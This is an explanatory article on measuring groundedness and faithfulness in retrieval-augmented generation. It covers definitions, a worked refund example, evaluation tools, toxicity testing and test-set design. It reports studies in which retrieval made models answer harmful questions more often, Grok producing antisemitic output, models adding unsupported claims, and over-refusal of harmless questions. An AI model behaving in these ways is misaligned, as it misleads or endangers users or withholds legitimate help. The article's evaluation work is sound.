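# Evaluating groundedness and faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation systems

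## What it means for an answer to be grounded in its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Customer-service assistants, legal research tools and AI search engines commonly work this way. The passages supply information that the model's training data may lack, such as a shop's current refund policy, and readers can check the answer against them. The answer may still not match the passages, because the model can misread one, add details that appear in none of them, or cite the wrong one.

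Groundedness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in the answer. It is a narrower property than truth, and people who run or read evaluations often confuse the two.

### From question to cited answer

Developers start by cutting their documents into short passages and indexing them, before anyone asks a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name.

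A search component, called the retriever, scores passages against the user's question. Lewis and colleagues converted the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and took the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. Other retrievers score passages by the words they share with the question. Either way, the retriever keeps only the top-ranked passages, typically five or ten. Some systems then reorder the top candidates with a slower, more accurate model.

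Software pastes the remaining passages, usually numbered, into the prompt with the question and some instructions. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses a typical set of instructions, which require the model to answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages are insufficient. The model then writes the answer, including the citations, one word fragment at a time.

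The retrieved context is the set of passages in the prompt when the model generates its answer. It does not include documents in the collection that the retriever missed.

Retrieval-augmented generation doesn't force the model to take its words from the retrieved context. The model also stores a great deal of information from training in its parameters, and it can mix the two sources within a single sentence. Lewis and colleagues observed this when their model wrote about Hemingway. One retrieved document strongly influenced the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*, but its influence then faded because the model could finish the title without it.

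### One answer, four claims

Take an invented shop whose assistant runs on this design. A customer who bought headphones on 3 March asks whether they can still go back and how the refund works. The retriever returns two passages from the shop's help pages:

- Passage 1: "Customers may return any item within 30 days of purchase for a full refund. The customer pays for return shipping."
- Passage 2: "The shop sends the refund to the original payment card within five business days of receiving the item."

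The assistant answers: "You can return the headphones within 30 days of purchase for a full refund (passage 1). Return shipping is free (passage 1). The refund goes to the card you paid with (passage 2). You can also hand the headphones in at any of our stores."

Suppose also that the shop cut its return window to 14 days last month and nobody updated the help page. Customers do pay for return shipping, and the stores do accept returns. This gives the following results for the four claims.

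| Claim | Retrieved context | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 30 days | Passage 1 supports it | Yes | No, the window is now 14 days |
| Refund goes to the card | Passage 2 supports it | Yes | Yes |
| Shipping is free | Passage 1 contradicts it | No | No |
| Stores accept returns | Neither passage addresses it | No | Yes |

A system can get a perfect groundedness score and still give customers wrong answers. Suppose it retrieves an outdated policy and accurately reports the 30-day deadline stated there. The answer should pass a groundedness check because it matches its source; the error is in the document collection. To catch the error, an evaluator has to measure factual correctness, or whether the answer is true, by checking it against separate evidence such as the current policy.

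The claim about stores has the opposite problem. It is correct, but the model produced it without any support in the passages. Lewis and colleagues measured how often something like this happens on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer, their system still gave it 11.8% of the time. (Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, so the figure is not a pure measure of recall from training.)

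A claim that the sources don't support counts against groundedness even when it is true. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for this. Details such as what a subscription includes vary between plans and change over time, so an operator wants them to come from the official documents even when the model's recollection is right. A reader who has only the retrieved passages also cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

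A grounded answer can still be irrelevant. If the assistant had replied only that refunds go to the original card, its answer would be grounded and true, but the customer would not know whether the headphones can be returned. An evaluation that scores only groundedness will reward systems for answering less. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* therefore includes separate measures for groundedness, relevance, and completeness (whether the response leaves out anything critical).

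How the model arrived at a claim also matters. Retailers commonly refund the original card, so the model could have written that claim from its training data and attached passage 2 afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The last condition, causal faithfulness, matters if the shop switches to store credit, because a model that never relied on passage 2 may keep promising a card refund after the passage changes. The finished answer looks the same whether or not the model relied on the passage, so researchers test for causal faithfulness by altering the passages and seeing what the model does.

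### Contradicted claims and unaddressed claims

The claims about shipping and stores both fail the groundedness check, for different reasons. A source text R entails a claim c, written R ⊨ c, if a reader who accepts R must also accept c. R contradicts c if it entails the negation, written R ⊨ ¬c. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that failing to entail a claim is a weaker condition than contradicting it. Passage 1 contradicts the shipping claim because it rules out free shipping, but neither passage entails or contradicts the claim about store returns.

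Valjakka and colleagues use this to define two tests for a whole answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that R does not entail. It fails on factual correctness if any claim contradicts R or any specific, checkable claim is untrue. A correct answer with a true extra detail that R does not entail therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. In their study, R was a short reference answer to a quiz-style question, where penalizing true elaboration makes little sense. They say explicitly that in RAG the stricter test, faithfulness, is often the intended one.

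Evaluators differ on whether to separate claims that contradict the sources from claims that have no basis in them. Yu and colleagues label each claim entailed, contradicted or baseless. The annotators for *VeriTrail* (2025), a hallucination detection method, marked refuted claims separately from claims with insufficient evidence, but the researchers then merged both into "not fully supported". Merging is fine for a headline score, but it loses information that is useful for repairs. A contradiction suggests that the model misread a retrieved passage, while a baseless claim suggests that it filled a gap in the sources.

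A claim can also contradict the context and still be true. If the shop had made return shipping free in the same revision that shortened the return window, the assistant's claim about shipping would be true even though it contradicts passage 1.

### Where the standard came from

Researchers studied these distinctions in automatic summaries before RAG systems were common. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by machines and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained material that the article did not support. The paper separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the document, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add information from elsewhere. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

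The rest were true. For example, one summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they improved the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. Pretrained models, the forerunners of today's systems, had the highest share of true additions, so the 90% figure probably doesn't describe current models well.

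*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a general standard for groundedness called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s meets the standard for source passages P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The sentence first has to make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the annotator judges the longer version. In evaluations of this kind, a claim is a single factual statement worded so that someone can check it alone.

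By design, the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework does not assess whether the source is true or the reply is relevant. When a user asked when the British Invasion in music happened, one system replied with a list of bands, and annotators correctly marked the reply as attributable. Trained annotators agreed fairly well on attribution, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

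### What counts as support

The "according to" test does not specify how much reasoning or background knowledge the hearer may add to the passage. Working out Harrison's age at the album's release requires subtracting one date from another. Rashkin and colleagues also give the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, paired with a source that lists the lengths of three films. The hearer has to add the lengths and know that those three films are the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic but leave users of their standard to decide how much else the hearer may add.

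Common knowledge is harder to handle because people differ in what they know. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament, when the source article reports only that he collected six green jackets. Readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will see the claim as supported, while others may think it was invented. The paper labels a sentence "out-dependent" if the document entails it only when combined with outside knowledge. On average, about 9% of model-written summary sentences were out-dependent. Even leading models such as GPT-5 produced outright hallucinations in about 6% of sentences, so whether out-dependent sentences count as grounded can affect a score more than the clear errors do.

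The refund example shows how two sensible rules can lead to different judgments. Suppose the assistant had added that the shop will send the money within a week of receiving the headphones, while Passage 2 gives five business days.

- A strict rule appears in an evaluation prompt from *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate faithfulness. The source must directly support the claim or trivially entail it, and in case of doubt the evaluator marks the claim as not faithful. Five business days can run past a week when a public holiday intervenes, so the claim fails.
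- A more lenient rule applies the "according to" test and lets the hearer use arithmetic and everyday knowledge. Most customers would agree that, according to the help page, the shop sends the money within a week. The claim passes.

A shop that gets complaints about late refunds has reason to prefer the strict rule, and a news summarizer could reasonably choose the lenient one. Evaluators must not leave the choice to each annotator. The written rule should also cover whether facts in the user's question count as evidence. "You have until 2 April" follows from passage 1 only with the purchase date, which the customer supplied. The rule should cover names as well, since three of five annotators for Rashkin and colleagues rejected a claim about an award to Ann Veneman because the source used only "she" and "Veneman".

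### How tools use the words

Evaluation software uses "groundedness" and "faithfulness" for several different measurements. In Ragas, a widely used evaluation library, the *Faithfulness* metric counts a claim as faithful if the retrieved context supports it. In DeepEval, another library, the *Faithfulness* metric by default counts a claim as faithful if it does not contradict the context. Two of the four claims in the refund answer pass under the Ragas definition, and three pass under the DeepEval default because nothing in the passages contradicts the claim about stores. However, DeepEval's FAQ describes the stricter behavior, in which a true claim counts as unfaithful if it is absent from the retrieved text.

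Sources define "faithfulness", "groundedness" and "hallucination" differently, so a reported score means little without its definition. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* describes faithfulness as drawing information from the documents and not from training data. Microsoft's standard groundedness score, on a scale of 1 to 5, also falls when a response is irrelevant to the question, while its Groundedness Pro gives a yes-or-no result for whether all the content is grounded. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses "faithfulness" and "grounding" for accuracy on two different sets of questions. IBM's risk catalogue, which Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) present in *AI Risk Atlas*, uses "hallucination" for content that is untrue with respect to the model's input or its training data, and lists lack of groundedness as a synonym.

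From here on, groundedness and faithfulness both mean the degree to which the retrieved context supports the claims in an answer, whether or not they are true. The stricter property is called "causal faithfulness". Factual correctness means agreement with the world. A hallucination is a claim that the retrieved context contradicts or does not support. The assistant's true remark about store returns is therefore a hallucination, while its outdated 30-day deadline is a grounded claim.

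## Deciding what to test: unsupported claims or toxic content

A team with limited testing time has to divide it between groundedness and toxicity, meaning hateful, abusive, sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content in the output. The two need different test questions and different judges, so work on one rarely carries over to the other. Companies that develop general-purpose models report on harmful content more consistently than on other social impacts, while people who build legal, clinical and document-search tools often worry about invented facts.

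### How the two kinds of testing differ

| | Groundedness testing | Toxicity testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ordinary questions that users would ask, including some that the documents can't answer | Provoking prompts that invite harmful content, plus harmless prompts that look similar |
| What the judge must see | The answer and the retrieved context | The output alone, or the output with the user's prompt |
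| Unit | Usually one claim | Usually one whole response |
| Score | Share of claims that the context supports | Share of responses that the judge flags as harmful |
| Who can label it | Anyone who can read the sources closely, or a lawyer or clinician for specialist material | General annotators with a written policy, and people who know the culture concerned |
| Cost of a false alarm | The system withholds a correct answer, or a reviewer rereads the sources for nothing | The system refuses a legitimate request or removes harmless text |

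The biggest practical difference is what the judge must see. Most people can recognize an insult on its own, but they would have to read a shop's help page to tell whether it supports the sentence "Return shipping is free". A toxicity tester can therefore often work from an ordinary chat log, while a groundedness tester needs a log that also stores the passages the model received with each question.

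False alarms also have different causes. A strict groundedness judge may reject a fair paraphrase, such as "within a week" for "within five business days". A toxicity filter may flag words that are harmless in context. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that a block list of offensive words fails on a music catalogue because the lyrics contain every bad word.

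### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose the shop's assistant politely tells a customer that the shop accepts opened headphones for a ten-dollar fee, but the help pages mention no such fee. A toxicity judge will pass the answer because nothing in it is offensive, while a groundedness judge that has the help pages should fail it.

Conversely, an answer can be grounded but toxic if it repeats a hateful document. Suppose the shop also indexes customer reviews, and one review attacks an ethnic group. A customer asks what other buyers think of the headphones, the retriever returns that review, and the assistant quotes it word for word with the correct attribution. The answer is fully grounded because the reviewer did write those words, but a toxicity judge should still flag it.

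The shop would call that quotation a failure, but a historian searching an archive of wartime propaganda would not, because the historian needs the tool to quote its sources accurately. A toxicity policy therefore has to specify how to treat quoted material, and the right rule depends on the product.

Scores for unsupported claims and toxic content cannot replace each other. A system may fail both tests with one sentence, for instance by accusing a real person, in abusive terms, of an invented crime.

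### What model developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines how much developers and outsiders publish about the social impacts of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which RAG products run. It draws on 186 reports that developers released with their models, 248 sources published after release (mostly by third parties), and interviews with 10 people at for-profit and nonprofit developers.

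Annotators gave each report a score from 0 to 3 in seven categories: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and moderators. A 0 means the report describes no evaluation, and a 1 means it mentions one only vaguely. A 2 means it includes a concrete result but little about the method, and a 3 means it includes enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

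Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence, was on average the most consistently reported category in both frequency and detail, though the reporting was not always thorough. In the developers' own release reports, Google averaged 2.0 for sensitive content, OpenAI 1.29 and Mistral 0.45.

The interviewees gave reputation and ease of measurement as the two main reasons for the attention to toxic content. One interviewee said companies "tend to be very focused on toxicity" because it already has a place in corporate risk management, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely linked to reputational harm. Another said sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the evaluator has settled on a cultural background, while the other categories are "fairly nebulous and hard to measure".

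These findings help explain why toxicity gets more attention than topics such as labor conditions, but they can't show that it gets more attention than hallucination, because none of the seven categories covers hallucination or groundedness. Reuel and colleagues also left out finished products built on the models, so a bank's private tests of its own document assistant would not appear in their data.

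Counting the hallucination and toxicity tests in release documents would allow a more direct comparison, but developers report few results on shared benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows which of nine responsible-AI benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. The nine include SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, and Toxic WildChat. Most entries were empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal tests but rarely disclose them in a comparable form. SimpleQA also gives the model no documents to answer from, so even a complete set of results would not measure groundedness.

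### What product teams worry about

People who build products on these models describe other concerns. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom use a foundation model through an API instead of training their own. Six worked on retrieval or question answering, and others on products such as clinical documentation, voice assistants and creative writing tools.

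A researcher who works on legal document analysis said, "My employer cares most about not having hallucinations", and added that the vendor and the users might each care about something else. Lawyers check the legal product's answers for accuracy. The researcher found thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of little use because a legal answer can go wrong in several ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. An engineer on a healthcare speech system worried that one wrong word could negate an entire clinical report. For an engineer whose tool automates business processes, evaluation included checking that the system had referenced the right file.

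Only three of the 19 practitioners were using language models to judge outputs. One, who works on case management software, checked whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the retrieved information, and the healthcare engineer's team scored outputs for truthfulness and completeness. Human judgment was more common, with 17 participants collecting feedback from users, 15 consulting experts, and 12 beginning with informal "vibe checks", in which a developer tries the system and forms an impression.

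Larger companies have also relied on manual work. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. In that study, teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

The case management team chose groundedness as a compromise. In a meeting to agree on what to measure, the participant discovered that designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about completely different things. They settled on groundedness, the option that colleagues were "rejecting the least", partly because the product managers could understand that it measures whether customer-provided documents support the answer.

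The team didn't know how to act on its groundedness score. When the participant asked what should happen if the score came out at 0.5, the developers' best reply was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for cases where a team gathers evaluation data but can't turn it into specific improvements. This gap affected 17 of the 19 participants.

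They trace the gap to two causes. Some results are too vague to act on. For example, one tester found a training chatbot patronizing, and the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. Other results are precise but don't identify the faulty component. A low groundedness score could come from the search component, the prompt, the model or a combination, and finding out which takes further tests.

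A team can avoid part of the problem by deciding before the test which score would delay a release and who would investigate it. The same is true for toxicity, although a single abusive reply is easier to act on than an average score because a developer can block it.

The researchers recruited a small sample through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so the results don't show what share of all companies check groundedness. Automated checks may also have become more common since early 2025.

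### What surveys of adopters show

Surveys of companies that use AI consistently rank inaccuracy high among the risks. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026, with respondents who were responsible for or had expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. 74% called inaccuracy a relevant risk, the highest share for any risk, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. Inaccuracy had been at 60% a year earlier, according to Stanford HAI, which published the full list of 15 risks. Organizational reputation was at 37%, and equity and fairness at 30%.

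Toxic content was not among the 15 options, so we can't conclude that companies fear inaccuracy more than toxic output. A manager worried about an abusive chatbot might have chosen reputation, regulatory compliance or nothing at all. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, with 1,719 participants, that included a question about which risks organizations were working to mitigate. Its list of risks also includes inaccuracy but not toxic content.

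"Inaccuracy" is also broader than a lack of groundedness, because it includes grounded answers drawn from outdated documents.

### Why the priorities differ

The interviews directly support two explanations: reputational risk and ease of measurement. The rest of the account below is inferred from how the products work and who buys them, because none of these studies compared similar teams or their testing budgets.

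A general-purpose chatbot takes requests on any subject from anyone, and its worst outputs can become public within hours. In July 2025, according to Stanford HAI, xAI's chatbot Grok used antisemitic language and praised Adolf Hitler soon after an update relaxed its safety filters. Users shared screenshots, and xAI temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies. A developer therefore has good reason to test for toxic content before release. It can measure groundedness only on sample documents, because it doesn't know which hospital records or contracts its customers will later load.

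The builder of a document assistant is in a different position, because customers supply the documents and can compare the answers with them. Lawyers using a research tool are unlikely to spend much time provoking it into abuse, but they will ask it thousands of ordinary questions, and any answer might contain an invented case. Unsupported claims are therefore probably the most frequent serious failure.

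Legal risk probably reinforces both tendencies, since the rules on false statements to customers differ from those on harmful content. An interviewee in Reuel and colleagues' study said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation.

A team may also test for toxicity because the tools are easier to use, even when unsupported claims are the larger risk for its users. A developer can download a ready-made harm classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, and apply it to text from almost any system. IBM offers a small model that detects only hate, abuse and profanity, intended for products that need fast, cheap filtering. A groundedness judge needs several passages as input along with each answer, so the developer first has to build a system that saves those passages.

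### Retrieval can change safety behavior

A model's published safety results may not hold after a team adds retrieval, even if the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this on 11 models. Each model answered 5,592 harmful questions, once without documents and once with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and a safety classifier judged the responses. These tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, which is broader than whether it uses hateful language.

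Eight of the 11 models were markedly less safe with retrieval. The share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low. Harmful documents explain only part of the change. Just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time when every document was safe.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses that followed safe documents and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model took harmless information from a document and used it harmfully. At other times it added harmful material from its training data, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Responses of the second kind are ungrounded as well as unsafe, so a groundedness judge might catch some of the harmful content that a toxicity judge misses. The researchers did not test this.

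Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the effects of different documents more cleanly. They chose the documents themselves, which removed the influence of the retriever, and ran 346 harmful questions on five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions:

- **No documents.** The model answered from its training data alone.
- **A document with the answer.** One of the supplied Wikipedia articles contained the harmful information.
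- **Documents on the topic.** The articles covered related matters but did not contain the answer.
- **Random documents.** The articles covered unrelated, safe subjects.

All five models gave the most unsafe responses when a document contained the answer, and the fewest when the documents were random. When documents were merely on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses at roughly their original rates or below, Phi slightly above, and Qwen clearly above. The danger from safe documents that An and colleagues reported therefore seems to depend on the model. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, so they don't show which differences between models are responsible.

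The results also show how a harmful answer can score well on groundedness. If a model finds dangerous information in a document and repeats it accurately, its answer is grounded. Among these five models, the share of harmful questions answered correctly rose sharply when the documents contained the answer, from 15.9% to 82.9% for Qwen.

A refusal can also make a model look safer than it is. When given random documents, many models declined because the documents didn't contain the information. These abstentions don't show that a model would decline if a later search found the right document. An and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemma-7B, which looked safe with retrieval but also refused 22.2% of harmless questions in a test of its ability to use documents. Evaluators should record why a system refused and include harmless questions in the safety test.

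Measurements of harm depend on the classifier used. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three safety classifiers, which follow different policies, and found pairwise agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.47 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions about fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses and WildGuard flagged 16.2%. Toxicity rates, like groundedness scores, should be reported with the definitions used.

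Both studies examined open models or models from 2024, and neither included the filters that a commercial system normally has. They still give a strong reason to run safety tests on the assembled system, with its own retriever, documents and instructions.

### Using one model for both checks

A guardrail model inspects prompts or outputs and flags those that break a rule. Most early guardrail models looked only for harmful content. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes a family of guardrail models that IBM researchers trained to check groundedness too. These models can check a prompt or response for social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behavior, and a prompt for attempts to get around a model's safety rules. For RAG systems, they can also check whether the retrieved context is relevant, whether the response is grounded in it, and whether the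 response addresses the question.

Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.871 on harmful-content benchmarks and 0.854 on RAG hallucination benchmarks. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the two figures come from different benchmarks, they don't show that the model is better at detecting harm than hallucination. They also don't give the error rate at any particular cutoff, which a team needs to know before it blocks answers automatically.

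The training data reflects who can label each risk. For the harm categories, three people independently labeled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, using a written guide with short definitions and examples. For the RAG risks, the researchers generated synthetic data.

Even with one model, a developer who wants both checks has to run it twice, with different settings and inputs. In a worked example from IBM, the groundedness check receives a short text about Andy Warhol's film *Eat* and a response that says it was first shown on December 24, 1922. The text gives July 16, 1964; the 1922 date is the birthday of the man who showed the film. The model can flag the error only because it has the text. In another example, which checks for an attempt to get around safety rules, the model receives only the user's message.

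The model returns a single yes or no for the whole text, so its groundedness result does not measure the share of claims that are supported. IBM trained and tested it only on English. The newer Granite Guardian 4.1 also covers both groups of risks and supports only English, according to its listing on Ollama.

The headphone shop should spend most of its testing time on ordinary questions about returns and refunds, because customers ask them every day and a wrong answer costs somebody money. It should also run a smaller set of abusive and harmful prompts through the same retriever and instructions. That set should grow if the shop starts indexing customer reviews, because strangers write them and the shop may not have checked them. A public assistant that searches the open web would need a more even split from the start.

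## Building the test set

A groundedness test set contains each question, the passages the model received, the answer it gave, and human labels showing which claims in the answer the passages support. To build one, the headphone shop would sample questions, save a fixed version of its help pages, run the assistant, and have people label the answers using written rules. The shop could later use the same labels to check an automatic judge.

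### Sampling the questions

Questions from real users are the best starting point because they include the typing errors, missing details and mistaken assumptions the assistant must handle. If the shop wants its score to describe ordinary traffic, it should draw these questions at random from its logs, since a set of only complaints would overstate the error rate. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 cases that a team keeps under version control and reruns after every change. The cases should cover each main use and include some inputs that trigger known failures.

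Real logs have gaps, however. A new product has no logs, and customers haven't yet asked about last week's policy change. Privacy is another obstacle. Researchers can rarely get real company records, as Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *WINSYN*.

Teams can fill the gaps with machine-written questions. The simplest method is to give a language model a passage and ask for a question that the passage answers. These questions tend to reuse the passage's wording, which makes retrieval easier. They also don't test abstention, where the system declines to answer because its sources don't settle the question, since the collection nearly always contains the answer. Many are defective. Human checkers for *DKL* (2026) judged 24 of 100 machine-written question-answer pairs to be ill-formed.

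Sutradhar and colleagues use a more elaborate method. Their software expands a short account of a project into employees, tasks and daily work diaries, then uses the diaries to write questions, answers and the employees' emails. The system under test receives only the emails. Because the questions and emails share one source, the researchers have a firm basis for each correct answer, even when a later email reverses an earlier decision. The models generating this material still made mistakes, such as describing a task in terms of events that hadn't happened yet, so the software needs extensive checks. It also isn't meant to reproduce some features of real correspondence, such as the way a brief "sounds good" can commit the sender and close a thread.

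The shop should therefore compute its main score from real questions. For situations that rarely appear in its logs, it should use machine-written questions, each checked by a person, and report that score separately.

### Freezing the documents and storing the context

Next, the shop saves a dated copy of its help pages and runs every test against that copy. Otherwise, an edit to a page could change a score, and the shop might credit or blame the model.

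Evaluators should also check which questions the frozen documents can answer. For *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), do Rosario, Younes and Pires collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into three commercial RAG products. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions to test whether the products would decline to answer.

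For each answer, the log should hold the exact text that reached the model, after any shortening or reordering. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) shows that shortening passages can change how claims are scored. Its automatic scorer read only the first part of long passages and rejected 14 claims that both human annotators accepted. All 14 had a passage longer than the cutoff. After a correction, the scorer rated ten of them supported and four partly supported.

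The log should also include the instructions. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered from their log, after the test, that one of the three products had never received the instruction to decline when it lacked an answer. Some newer systems search several times for one question. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a system that finds a server's ID in one place and has to look up its specifications in another. A tester needs the passages from both searches to judge the answer.

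### Which cases to include

A random sample may contain few situations in which models invent things, so the shop should add such situations deliberately. The examples below all use the question "Can I return headphones I bought on sale, and who pays for shipping?"

| Case | What the passages contain | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The rules for sale items and for shipping | Answers both parts |
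| Partly insufficient | The shipping rule only | Answers the shipping part and says the sale rule is missing |
| Wholly insufficient | Opening hours and gift cards | Declines |
| Near-match | The sale rules for business customers | Declines, or says whom the rules cover |
| Conflicting | One page that allows sale returns and one that forbids them | Points out the conflict, or follows the newer page if the dates settle it |

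Partial evidence can be particularly hard to judge. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) took 400 supported examples from each of two datasets and made three unsupported versions of each example, by contradicting the evidence, swapping in a similar but wrong source, or leaving only weak or incomplete evidence. It tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts, the detector's AUC with Llama-3 was 0.99 for contradictions, 0.98 for wrong sources and 0.86 for partial evidence. The differences were much smaller on a set of biomedical questions, where wrong sources were slightly harder than partial evidence for some models.

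A team can construct the questions and passages, but the answers should come from a real system working normally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), one fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on a benchmark whose hallucinations a model had produced on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks with naturally occurring ones. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that are flagged.

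### Deciding whether the context suffices

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition for sorting these cases. A question Q has sufficient context C if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the shop's outdated help page is sufficient context for a question about the return window. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the correct answer in advance.

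A passage can be on topic and still not contain enough information to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which laboratory housed the room that gave the "404" error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means doesn't help, while one that names CERN does. Ambiguity can also make a passage insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

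Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand for whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, without looking at the correct answers or any model's response. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context matched 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label three public benchmarks and found that 55.4% of the questions in one of them, Musique, had insufficient context, even though the benchmark supplies the passages itself.

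They ran four models on the sorted questions. The larger ones did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Adding retrieved passages made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

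Both publications use "hallucinate" for a wrong answer, not an unsupported one. Models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, sometimes by guessing on a yes-or-no question and sometimes by drawing on what they learned in training. A groundedness judge would fail many of those correct answers as unsupported.

The overall hallucination rate depends on both the model and how often the retrieved context is sufficient. Suppose the shop's assistant makes an unsupported claim in 5% of answers when the context suffices and in 40% when it doesn't. If 80 of 100 questions have sufficient context, the overall rate is 12% (4 answers plus 8). If a worse retriever provides sufficient context for only 60, the overall rate rises to 19% (3 plus 16), although the model's two rates haven't changed. The shop should report the two rates separately, along with the share of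 questions that had sufficient context.

Retrieving more text won't necessarily raise that share. Joren and colleagues saw almost no gain when they extended the context from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) warn in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer contexts bring in irrelevant material that makes answers worse.

### Labeling the answers

The best-known template for human labeling of RAG answers is *RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024). Its 17,790 responses, written by six language models from 2023, include news summaries, descriptions of businesses and answers to everyday questions. Annotators highlighted the exact spans of text that the source did not support. They marked each span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle.

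In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and lists weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for pictures. The model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures, so the annotators marked those words as an evident conflict. They also marked details that might be true but weren't in the source, and gave these an extra tag so that other researchers could apply a looser rule.

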